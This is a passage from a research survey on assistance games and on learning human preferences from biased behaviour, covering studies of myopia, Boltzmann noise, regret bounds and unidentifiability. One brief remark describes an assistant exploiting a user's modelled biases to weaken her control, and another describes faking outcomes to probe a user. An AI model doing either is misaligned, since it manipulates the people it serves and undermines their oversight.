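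| Adding present and future | Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopic discount | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Discounting | Myopic planning | Looks only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

The extremal person would choose 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, as Harriet did. Chan and colleagues count this as a bias, while Russell was willing to accept it as Harriet's preference.

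The experiments used simulated people because nobody has an independent record of what real people want. With real people, experimenters would have to infer preferences from behaviour or self-reports, and they would never find out if their theory of human error was wrong.

The experiments used three kinds of environment. The first was a set of 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The second was a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards, where one step in five goes sideways. The third was a driving task in which a car merges into traffic. The assistant knew the person's exact bias, watched the person act and updated its beliefs. Its score was the log loss, −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

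In the random problems, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the assistant learned more than it did from a rational person, given 30 steps of behaviour. Optimism was the most informative, followed by a setting of the control bias that makes people underrate their control, and then mild Boltzmann noise (β = 0.1 on the scale used here). Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

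The myopia example shows how a bias can help. In the grid, one reward is worth 4 and can be reached safely by a detour around a hole. A smaller reward is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person makes the detour in both cases, while someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1. An assistant that starts with even odds on the two values learns nothing about them from watching the rational person, because she would do the same either way. It can infer the value from the short-sighted person's choice, provided that it models her as short-sighted.

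The driving task gave the same pattern. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much she valued speed. The assistant's log loss was 1.383, which corresponds to a 25% probability on the true reward function, the same as guessing among the four possibilities. Drivers who planned five or three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. For them, the log loss fell to 0.824 and 0.690 respectively, or probabilities of about 44% and 50%.

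Chan and colleagues also prove that in some problems rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a full description of a Boltzmann person's behaviour reveals everything. For instance, suppose one option is better than another by either 1 unit or 3. A rational person takes the better option in both cases, but a Boltzmann person errs more often if the gap is 1, so a long enough record of their choices tells the two cases apart. The assistant has to know β, though, because a gap of 3 at β = 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 1 at β = 1/3.

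These results concern how much a person's behaviour reveals about what she wants, whereas a guarantee concerns how well she does. The driver who leaves the road reveals her taste for speed by driving badly. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. This would be a form of teaching, like that of the human in the paperclip game who gave up 0.02 to steer the assistant. That human chose a sacrifice that brought a net gain, but nothing ensures that a biased person's mistakes will do the same.

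### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues then had the assistant wrongly model every person as Boltzmann-rational, the usual default, when the person in fact had one of the other biases. The damage was far larger than any difference between the biases when the assistant modelled them correctly, and it could leave the assistant with a worse estimate than its initial guess.

In the grid, a person who plans at most four steps ahead can see only the nearer reward, so she walks to it. Suppose the far reward is worth 4 to her and the near one 1, but the assistant considers the reverse equally likely. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the probability that she walks to the near reward is about 5% given the true values and 95% given the reverse. The probability the assistant assigns to the true values therefore falls from 50% to about 5% after one walk and about 0.01% after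 three. An assistant with the right model would stay at 50%, because it would know that she'd have taken the same walk in both cases. More data makes the mistaken assistant more confident, which gives it less reason to wait for a veto.

The human model does not have to be perfect, however. In many cases, an assistant that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true when the assistant confused the two kinds of myopia, mistaking a short planning horizon for heavy discounting or the reverse. Chan and colleagues conclude that it is probably easier to learn how people err than to make them rational.

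That conclusion goes beyond the experiments, which gave the assistant a model of the bias rather than requiring it to learn one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant needs a precise model to benefit from irrationality. They also note that *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, an earlier attempt to learn biases with neural networks, achieved very little improvement over assuming Boltzmann noise. Critics have also proved that no assistant can learn a person's biases from behaviour without some prior assumptions.

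### Solving the game with an erring human

Even with a good human model, someone has to compute what the assistant should do. The original method for solving assistance games treats the human and the assistant as one planner. At each step, the planner picks an action for the assistant and a rule for the human that assigns an action to each possible reward function. If both have four actions and there are five possible reward functions, the planner has 4⁵ × 4 = 4,096 combinations to choose from at each step. The resulting policy is also optimal only if the human follows her part of it perfectly.

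Malik and colleagues found that the planner doesn't need to search through rules for the human. She knows her reward function, so for any candidate plan σ the planner can calculate what each of her actions would be worth to her. Let s stand for the state of the world together with the reward function, and T for the probability of moving to the next state s′. Then

Q(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · V(s′, σ after a_H)

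V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(a_H | Q) · Q(s, a_H, σ)

Here "σ after a_H" is what the assistant plans to do after seeing the human take action a_H, and π_H is the human model, which gives the probability of each action. For a rational human, π_H puts all the probability on the action with the highest Q. For a noisy human, π_H is the Boltzmann formula, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. The planner now compares four actions per step instead of 4,096 combinations. In a cooking task with three recipes, the computing time fell from 394 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

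The method finds the best policy for the human that π_H describes, so the guarantee holds only if π_H describes the real human correctly. Malik and colleagues also require π_H to depend only on the Q-values, which already reflect everything the assistant will do later. Many patterns of random error meet this requirement, but short-sightedness does not, because two situations can have the same long-run values and different short-run ones, and a short-sighted person would act differently in them.

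Malik and colleagues also tried the method on simulated people who made mistakes. In the cooking task, the person wants one of four recipes, and the assistant has to work out which one from the ingredients she adds. Some were teachers, who chose ingredients partly to inform the assistant, and others acted as if they were alone. The table gives the share of trials that ended with the right recipe.

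| Actual person | Assistant expects a rational teacher | Expects a noisy teacher | Expects a rational non-teacher | Expects a noisy non-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational non-teacher | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy non-teacher | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Noise did little harm when the person was teaching, and modelling it correctly raised success by about one percentage point. When the noisy person wasn't teaching, the correct model raised success from 36% to 48%, but it could not supply information missing from the person's behaviour. A follow-up added people with a systematic bias towards doing nothing, and teaching again mattered most.

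Real people may teach an assistant without being told to. In a pilot study with 12 participants, several said they behaved much the same with an assistant that expected teaching as with one that didn't, and one said they picked ingredients that would quickly rule out the wrong recipes. The assistant that expected teaching did clearly better only on the hardest version of the task, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants had a technical background, and all of them knew which assistant was which.

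### Inferring biases while giving advice

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) presents an assistant that infers a new user's reward function and biases, both unknown at the start, during a single task. The assistant only gives advice, of the form "have you considered this?", and the user makes every decision.

The assistant keeps a joint probability distribution over reward functions and biases, and updates it after each response. In its human model, the person first picks the best action she can think of, with Boltzmann noise. She then compares it with the advice and switches with probability

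1 / (1 + exp(−gain/β))

where the gain is how much better the advice looks to her. Her bias can distort this gain, so she may turn down good advice.

In the first experiment, simulated people planned a day trip by choosing among 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If such a person rejects a distant museum, an assistant that doesn't model anchoring will infer that she doesn't like museums. An assistant that models the bias can suggest a stop in between and offer the museum again once the route passes nearby. Over 75 runs, the assistant that inferred the bias did significantly better after 11 interactions than one that assumed nobody had it, and also better than one that assumed everybody did.

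In the second experiment, people who consistently overestimated or underestimated demand managed stock for three products over 50 periods. Without help, they earned an average of 123.7 over 20 runs. With advice they earned 185.5, close to the 187.6 earned by a machine that knew the true reward function and made all the decisions. An assistant that first watched the person and then took over earned 165.6 at best, even though it also inferred biases. So part of the benefit comes from leaving the decision with the person, who can ignore bad suggestions. Inferring the bias also helped, since assistants that assumed everyone was optimistic, pessimistic or unbiased did significantly worse.

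This is the most direct support for the view that an assistant can learn a person's errors while it helps. But the simulated people followed the same human model that the assistant used, and only the model's parameters were unknown to it. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the model is wrong, and they think a perfect model of people is unlikely. They add that some biases could lead a person to accept bad advice, and that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them to weaken that person's control.

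### Learning together over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (July 2026) take a different route, in which the assistant needs no human model at all. A person and an assistant play T rounds. In each round the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward but never the preference. The measure of success is assistance regret:

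regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward earned)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward approaches at least a fraction α of the best pair's. The guarantee of about 63% corresponds to α = 1 − 1/e. Regret grows as T^(3/4) in the first theorem and as T^(1/2) in the second, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The exponents follow from how the two players learn. After each round, the person's algorithm uses all her past preferences to compute a good joint plan for both players, and she plays her half of it. The algorithm is designed to change this plan only about √T times. The assistant does not see the plan, so it runs a separate learner for each action the person can take, which tracks the responses that have worked well. Such learners lose roughly √(Tp) if the best responses change p times, so p = √T gives √(T·√T) = T^(3/4).

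In the second theorem, the players avoid the relearning by agreeing on a code beforehand. Whenever the plan changes, the person plays a signal and then spells out the assistant's new policy through actions. With ten actions per player and a million rounds, the signal takes 12 rounds and the policy takes 10.

The missing 37% is due to computational difficulty, not human error. Suppose the person can press only one of k buttons, and each possible response satisfies some of her possible preferences. The best policy assigns responses to buttons so that together they satisfy as many preferences as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum is NP-hard. The paper's hardness result rests on this and on the conjecture that RP and NP differ, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast randomised algorithm. The limit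 applies to the worst case, so particular games may be easier.

The theorems let preferences change and relax several other assumptions of the original game. No central planner coordinates the players during play, and the assistant doesn't need a prior over reward functions or knowledge of how the person chooses. The first theorem holds for any assistant algorithm with the best possible tracking guarantee.

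The remaining conditions are still demanding:

- **The preferences must not react to play.** If an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds, there are games with only two human actions in which the players lose at least one sixth of a unit per round, compared with the best fixed pair, however long they play. Real preferences are not adversarial, but Russell's point that a useful robot affects what its owner wants means that this condition will rarely hold exactly.
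- **The assistant must see the true reward.** In practice this would probably be a rating from the person. Someone who rates an experience by its worst and last moments, like Kahneman's volunteers, would teach the assistant to serve the rating.
- **There must be enough rounds.** With ten actions each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the first theorem's bound falls to 0.1 per round only after about 10¹² rounds, or some two million years at one a minute. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.
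- **The person must run the prescribed algorithm.** She has to remember every past preference, optimise over joint plans and change her behaviour on schedule.

The paper gives no guarantee for people who depart from the algorithm, and does not list this among its limitations. Part of the proof still applies to them, because the bound on the assistant's learners holds however the person picks her actions, as long as she doesn't react to the assistant. Someone who always presses the tea button when she wants coffee would soon get coffee, since the assistant learns from the rewards what to do when she presses it. The assistant would do nearly as well as the best fixed responses to her habits. But if she presses the same button whatever she wants, the best fixed response may be poor, and the 63% guarantee no longer applies.

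## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate errors from wants

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant could infer a user's biases because its designers had listed the possible ones in advance. Chan and colleagues found that a biased choice can reveal more than a rational one, but this holds only if the assistant already knows the bias. Critics ask where an assistant would get such knowledge. If it watches someone eat cake every afternoon, it has to work out both what she wants and how well she pursues it, but she would behave the same way whether she strongly liked cake or had a weak will.

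### A person as a planner plus a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made the problem precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by describing a person in two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so p(R) is what the person does in every state. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

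The assistant in this setting knows how the world works and the whole of π, so it can already predict everything she does and would learn nothing by watching her longer. Its only remaining task is to find the right pair.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. They prove it by letting p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So every reward function is compatible with everything the person does.

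Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither a person's choices nor the ranking of outcomes, so it does no harm. Other ambiguities disappear if the assistant can watch a rational person in enough different environments, but the ambiguity that comes from irrationality can remain no matter how many it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this last problem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some extra assumption.

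An assistant that can't identify the reward function might still look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues limits what it can achieve. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of a policy π, meaning the value it loses under R compared with the best policy for R. Then for any policy π that the assistant might follow,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

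Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any of them. If a reward function R is possible, so is its negative, −R. The best outcome under R is the worst under −R, so a policy's regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst outcomes. At least one of the regrets must therefore be half the gap or more.

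Suppose that the assistant has to serve either cake or fruit, and that each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person it serves. The worst mistake loses 2. An assistant that always serves the same one risks that full loss. One that tosses a coin risks an average loss of 1, half as much, and no other rule does better. The bound describes the worst case, so an assistant with good reason to consider most reward functions improbable can expect to lose much less, but it can't get that reason from watching the person's behaviour.

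### Four explanations for a slice of cake

Suppose the person is offered cake or fruit and takes the cake. The first row of the table gives an explanation an ordinary observer might offer. The other three rows follow a method that Armstrong and Mindermann use to build a "degenerate" explanation of any policy.

| Explanation | How she chooses | What she wants | What an assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
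| Temptation | Fairly well, but she gives in to sweets | Fruit a little more than cake | Help her to choose fruit |
| Greedy planner | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Give her cake, and never improve on any of her choices |
| Anti-rational planner | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Give her fruit, and thwart all her other choices too |
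| No preference | She follows a fixed list of actions | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

The greedy and indifferent explanations imply that she never makes a mistake, and the anti-rational one implies that everything she does is a mistake. All of them fit the rest of her behaviour as well as they fit what she did with the cake.

The anti-rational explanation would also undo the off-switch theorem, because an anti-rational person blocks good actions and allows bad ones. In the earlier version of the game, an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. If the assistant thinks the person is equally likely to be perfectly rational or perfectly anti-rational, it expects a wrong answer half the time. Waiting is then worth 10(p − 0.5) and acting is worth 20(p − 0.5), so the assistant acts if p is above one half. If p is below one half, both are worth less than zero and it switches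 itself off, so it never has a reason to ask. The theorem therefore needs the assumption that people's answers are right more often than wrong, which no record of their behaviour can justify.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief, doesn't remove the degenerate explanations, even though they look contrived and the razor is the usual remedy for that. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

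A few extra lines of code can recover the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The greedy pair, for example, needs only the policy, a rule that gives a reward of 1 to the action the policy picks, and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward.

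A second argument works even if the reasonable pair of planner and reward function is simple. If the reward function is negated and the planner reverses the sign of its input, the behaviour stays the same but the wants become the opposite. This change adds only a few characters to the program, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's reward function from its negative.

How much "a few lines" adds depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs an enormous program, and the result would be false in that language. The length of the shortest program differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages in which conversions like those above add no more than some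 small amount c. They admit that "small" is a matter of intuition and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This seems a minor weakness, because ordinary languages have minus signs and loops, and the designer of the special language would already have to know the reasonable pair.

They also argue that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so the razor would favour the wrong answer. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's initial probability. An explanation 20 bits longer than its rival therefore starts at odds of about a million to one against, and no observation can improve those odds if both predict the same behaviour. In a short talk, Armstrong said the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which implies that every decision anyone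 makes is the best possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this part a conjecture, and their support for it is mostly qualitative. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. A reasonable pair has to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to define what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when researchers argued with them.

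These examples show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might contain her real wants and weaknesses. If so, the reasonable pair would be as simple as the degenerate ones or a few bits simpler. An assistant could not rely on so small a difference, and the pair with the minus signs would still be about as probable as the reasonable one.

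Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow a mixture that treats the person as greedy in some situations and as having no preferences in the rest.

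### Why better predictions do not reveal goals

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without a theorem, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. His "easy" problem gives the assistant unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The assistant has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

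A perfectly accurate model of a chess player only lets an assistant play as well as she does, blunders included. To do better, the assistant has to know which of her moves to discard, and accuracy, the usual measure of a model in machine learning, doesn't identify them. Christiano therefore called the model of her mistakes "the main affair". Existing models amounted to a rational agent plus random noise, and he doubted that an adequate one would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. A more principled approach might be to ask what the human brain is optimising, but he thought the most likely answer was reproductive success, which isn't what people want from an assistant.

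Christiano still called the approach a particularly promising angle on AI safety. He thought simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he expected them to fail for tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

An example in Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* suggests that an assistant could not escape the problem by looking inside the person's head. It describes a simple agent whose entire program is known. The agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. The same program fits three readings. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may have wanted the second button all along, and the switch freed it from an annoying social obligation. Or the switch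 may change which button it enjoys.

The same ambiguity matters whenever an assistant can influence the person it serves. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertising. A system that treats buyers as rational will conclude from their purchases that they really like the product.

### How far modest assumptions go

In the comments on Armstrong's essay, one reader objected that a few natural assumptions would be enough to separate errors from wants. The reader had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning, and argued that this ruled out every reward function on which the reader would have preferred to be stabbed. Similar facts would rule out many more. Armstrong replied that each such fact helps, but that so many wrong reward functions remain that excluding them all would amount to writing out human wants by hand. The reader thought it might be acceptable for a small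 proportion of harmful ones to remain. They didn't settle the matter, but two other attempts, one earlier and one later, show what a short list of assumptions can achieve.

Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its values, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, how noisy its choices are, how steeply it discounts the future and whether it foresees its own temptation. Their program infers all of these together. Alice, who gave in at the doughnut shop, did not foresee her temptation. A second agent, Beth, has similar tastes but takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnuts. The program can infer this motive, but it also allows for others. If the noodle shop was closed and Beth might not have known, she may have set out for noodles.

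The program avoids the degenerate explanations because its designers left them out. Its noise setting ranges from random choice to perfect choice, so an anti-rational agent has a probability of zero from the start. The remaining assumptions also affect the results. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent with three recorded trips preferred the café, and this figure rises if the program assigns a lower initial probability to high noise.

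Evans and colleagues had no independent record of what their agents wanted, so they used human judgement as the standard. They first showed 120 people an agent that had already gone to the café twice. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without any background and wrote their own explanations. The program's three most likely kinds of explanation matched the people's, and both rankings put false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation.

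50 people saw the three trips, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but it should be about 14 for 50 yes-or-no answers. The result is compatible with an even split. Even perfect agreement between the program and the people would only mean that they make similar assumptions about mistakes, and both could be wrong about a particular person.

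*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* used simulated people with known reward functions, so the researchers could check the assistant's answers. The assistant had to learn the whole planner with a neural network rather than choose from a list of biases. The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. There were twelve kinds of people: a rational one, five with systematic biases, and a noisy version of each. The assistant saw 8,000 policies.

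The researchers first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward function still fits the behaviour in every grid. They then tried two further assumptions. In the first version, the assistant knows the reward functions for 7,000 tasks, learns the planner from those and uses it to infer the reward functions for the other 1,000. In the second, it knows no reward functions but assumes that people are close to rational. It first trains its network on a simulated rational agent, then adjusts the planner and the reward functions together. The researchers scored each version by the share of the maximum reward that perfect planning with the inferred reward function would earn.

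| What the assistant does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes that everyone is rational | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, from a rational start | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, from a random start | 2.6% |

The assistant with the random start learned almost nothing about what people wanted, but it predicted their actions best. When the researchers moved the walls of the grids, it predicted 72.4% of a rational person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the assistant with the rational start. For a short-sighted person, the figures were 62.8% and 56.1%. One would expect this result from Christiano's argument.

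Either extra assumption was enough to separate errors from wants, and learning the planner raised scores by about 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming Boltzmann noise. But the neural network's imperfect planning lowered scores by about as much. For a rational person, an exact planner that assumed near-rationality scored 98.1%, while the two learning methods scored 87% and 89%. The exact planner also scored between 87.5% and 98.9% for the five people with systematic biases and no noise, probably because most of them still ended up at the best square, but it scored 8.7% for the person with only Boltzmann noise.

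The assumptions worked in these grids because they were true there. Each simulated person had the same bias in all 8,000 tasks, but the paper acknowledges that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### When people misread what happens to them

A person can also choose sensibly and still do badly because she misperceives the results. If her errors fade with experience, as in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, her later choices are better evidence of what she wants than her early ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that experience does not correct.

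The simulated person repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed success rate that she doesn't know. After each round, she correctly updates her beliefs based on what she thinks happened. She chooses by Thompson sampling, which means she draws one plausible success rate for each option from her beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. An observer sees her choices but not the outcomes.

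Suppose that she perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to her to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose two options have true success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, and u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, so that she perceives most outcomes the wrong way round. The first option seems to her to succeed at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the second at 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. She settles on the second option and loses an average of 0.2 successes per round. If the true rates were 0.32 and 0.44, a person with perfect perception would also settle on the second option, and would be right to do so.

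Biechy and colleagues prove that no observer can tell these two people apart by their choices, however long it watches. The proof goes round by round. If both have had the same apparent history, they have the same beliefs, so they choose each option with the same probability. Each option then seems to succeed equally often for both, so their histories stay equally likely. An observer that starts with even odds on the two explanations therefore never moves from them. In simulations with 10,000 records of each kind of person, machine-learning classifiers were right 50% of the time.

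The formula also shows when an undetectable distortion does harm. The perceived gap between two options equals the true gap multiplied by u − v. If u is larger than v, the gap shrinks but the better option still looks better, so the observer infers the correct ranking even though it can't detect the bias, and the person merely learns more slowly. In the example, u − v is −0.6, so a lead of 0.2 becomes a deficit of 0.12. A fixed distortion reverses the ranking only if it is so extreme that the person sees failures as successes more often than she sees successes as successes, much like the anti-rational planner.

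Biechy and colleagues confirmed in simulation that an observer that sees the outcomes can tell the two people apart. But their model assumes that she wants successes. If the assistant doesn't know that either, and sees her choose the 0.6 option over the 0.8 option, it can't tell whether she is making a mistake or likes that option, as with the cake.

### The confirmation trap and how to expose it

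With confirmation bias, the distortion depends on what the person already believes. Biechy and colleagues assume that she always notices a success but notices a failure with a probability of at most C(1 − m)^p, where m is her current estimate of the option's success rate, C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1. In one simulation, C is 1 and p is 2. If her estimate starts at 2/3, she notices one failure in nine. After ten apparent successes in a row, her estimate is 12/13 and she notices one failure in 169.

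As the biased person becomes more confident, she can start missing contrary evidence so quickly that she never notices another failure. Biechy and colleagues prove that she has a positive probability of staying with an inferior option forever if she initially gives little weight to the possibility that the other options are almost perfect. Her expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas an unbiased person's total loss grows only with the logarithm of that number.

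In the simulation, the four options had success rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the person started by favouring the first. After 1,000 rounds, the biased person had on average lost 17 times as much as the unbiased one, and in 1,824 of 4,000 runs she was stuck on the first option. An assistant that mistook her repeated choice for a preference would help her keep making it.

An observer that can interfere with outcomes can expose confirmation bias by making a person's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person lowers her estimate of the option and tries something else, while a person with strong confirmation bias sees most of the failures as successes and carries on. Biechy and colleagues prove that if she is confident enough at the start, a finite number of forced failures distinguishes the two with any desired reliability. In their simulations, the two patterns of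 choice were 90% separated after 16 rounds if the observer also dictated her choices, and after 27 if it interfered only when she picked the option herself. The theorem's guarantee required 260 rounds. The second method forced fewer failures on an unbiased person, an average of 9.6 instead of 16.1.

The test does not expose every distortion. If a person misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), she sees forced failures just as her unbiased counterpart does, so the test cannot tell them apart. In the example with v = 0.8, she would take most forced failures for successes, so her choices would eventually differ from her counterpart's, but the theorem doesn't establish how quickly. Biechy and colleagues have proved that behaviour alone cannot separate errors from wants when the distortion is fixed, but they leave open whether an observer could detect the more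 realistic confirmation bias just by watching.

They also have not tested the method on people. They concede that real users would probably give up long before a sixteenth consecutive failure, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They suggest low-stakes tests that use true counter-evidence and have the user's consent.

### What can break the tie, and at what price

The cake eater might say every evening that she wishes she had chosen fruit. But speech is also behaviour, and a complete policy already includes everything she would say. An assistant that considers her anti-rational will take her regret as further evidence that she wanted the cake. Her statements help only if the assistant assumes that she reports her wants more reliably than she acts on them. That is often plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values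 can change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook some of their own biases. Learning from tasks with known rewards also requires assumptions, because someone has to say what the person wanted in those tasks, and the assistant has to assume that she makes the same kinds of errors elsewhere.

Interventions give the assistant no new information in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, because it already knows how the person would respond to every one. Real assistants know much less, so a deliberate test can show them responses they would rarely see in everyday life. But the test by Biechy and colleagues works because it compares only two explanations and assumes that one of them is true. Someone who keeps going back to a restaurant after a run of bad meals may be ignoring the evidence, or may be fond of the owner.

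Evidence about how a person reasons can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want his money and expect her cards to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he'll win. An observer who could follow her reasoning would know which. This assumes that the observer can tell what the processes in her brain represent. Following the reasoning also wouldn't settle Armstrong's case of the two buttons, where the program is fully known and the question is which of its parts to count as a want.

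Shared norms help most in separating errors from wants, because the other kinds of evidence depend on them. People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and errors that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

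An assistant could be built on a set of such assumptions, for instance that people mostly act in their own interest and do not want to be stabbed. A guarantee that it will learn what a person wants from her behaviour requires some assumption of this kind, and holds only if the assumption is correct, or at least close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that no realistic human model will be free of error, so it matters how much harm a small error does.

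Shared norms also disadvantage people who depart from them. They describe what a community regards as a mistake, and communities differ. An assistant that treats sweets as a temptation will help many people who regret eating them, but it will also keep offering fruit to someone who has thought it over and wants cake.

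## The view that people have no single utility function to serve

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an assistant cannot find a person's reward function by watching her. More radical critics doubt that she always has one. If her preferences have gaps, conflict with each other or change, an assistant has no fixed quantity to maximise, and modelling her errors better won't create one. For example, someone who chooses cake today and fruit tomorrow may not be making a mistake on either day.

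### Gaps, cycles and reversals

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra $100 for staying would make her prefer to stay, and it probably wouldn't. An assistance game can't represent preferences like hers, because its reward function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes must be either equally good or one better than the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such preferences in real people.

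Preferences can also be circular. Suppose someone comparing flats two at a time prefers the one that is better on at least two of cost, size and distance from work. Flat A is the cheapest, the second largest and the furthest away. Flat B is the second cheapest, the smallest and the nearest. Flat C is the most expensive, the largest and the second nearest. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No three numbers can reproduce that order, and the game has no solution because for every flat there is another she prefers.

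*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses the example of a gym membership to show how a delay can reverse a choice. Suppose a workout tomorrow takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of health the day after, and the person divides each amount by one plus the delay in days. Today the workout is worth −6/2 + 10/3, or about 0.33, so she buys a cheap membership. Tomorrow it will be worth −6 + 10/2 = −1, and she'll stay at home.

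The original assistance game rules out such reversals by using a single discount factor, which shrinks value by the same proportion for each day of delay. This is the only form of discounting that never produces them. The usual way of solving the game also relies on Bellman's principle that the rest of a best plan is still best after its first step. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) points out that time-inconsistent preferences violate this principle. Researchers can still fit a discount factor to her behaviour, but *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that the result may be an artefact of the method rather than something she values.

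Defenders of utility functions reply that such preferences are errors because they cost people money. This is plausible for cycles. If the flat-hunter has A and will pay $1 for each improvement, she'll swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up with A again and $3 less.

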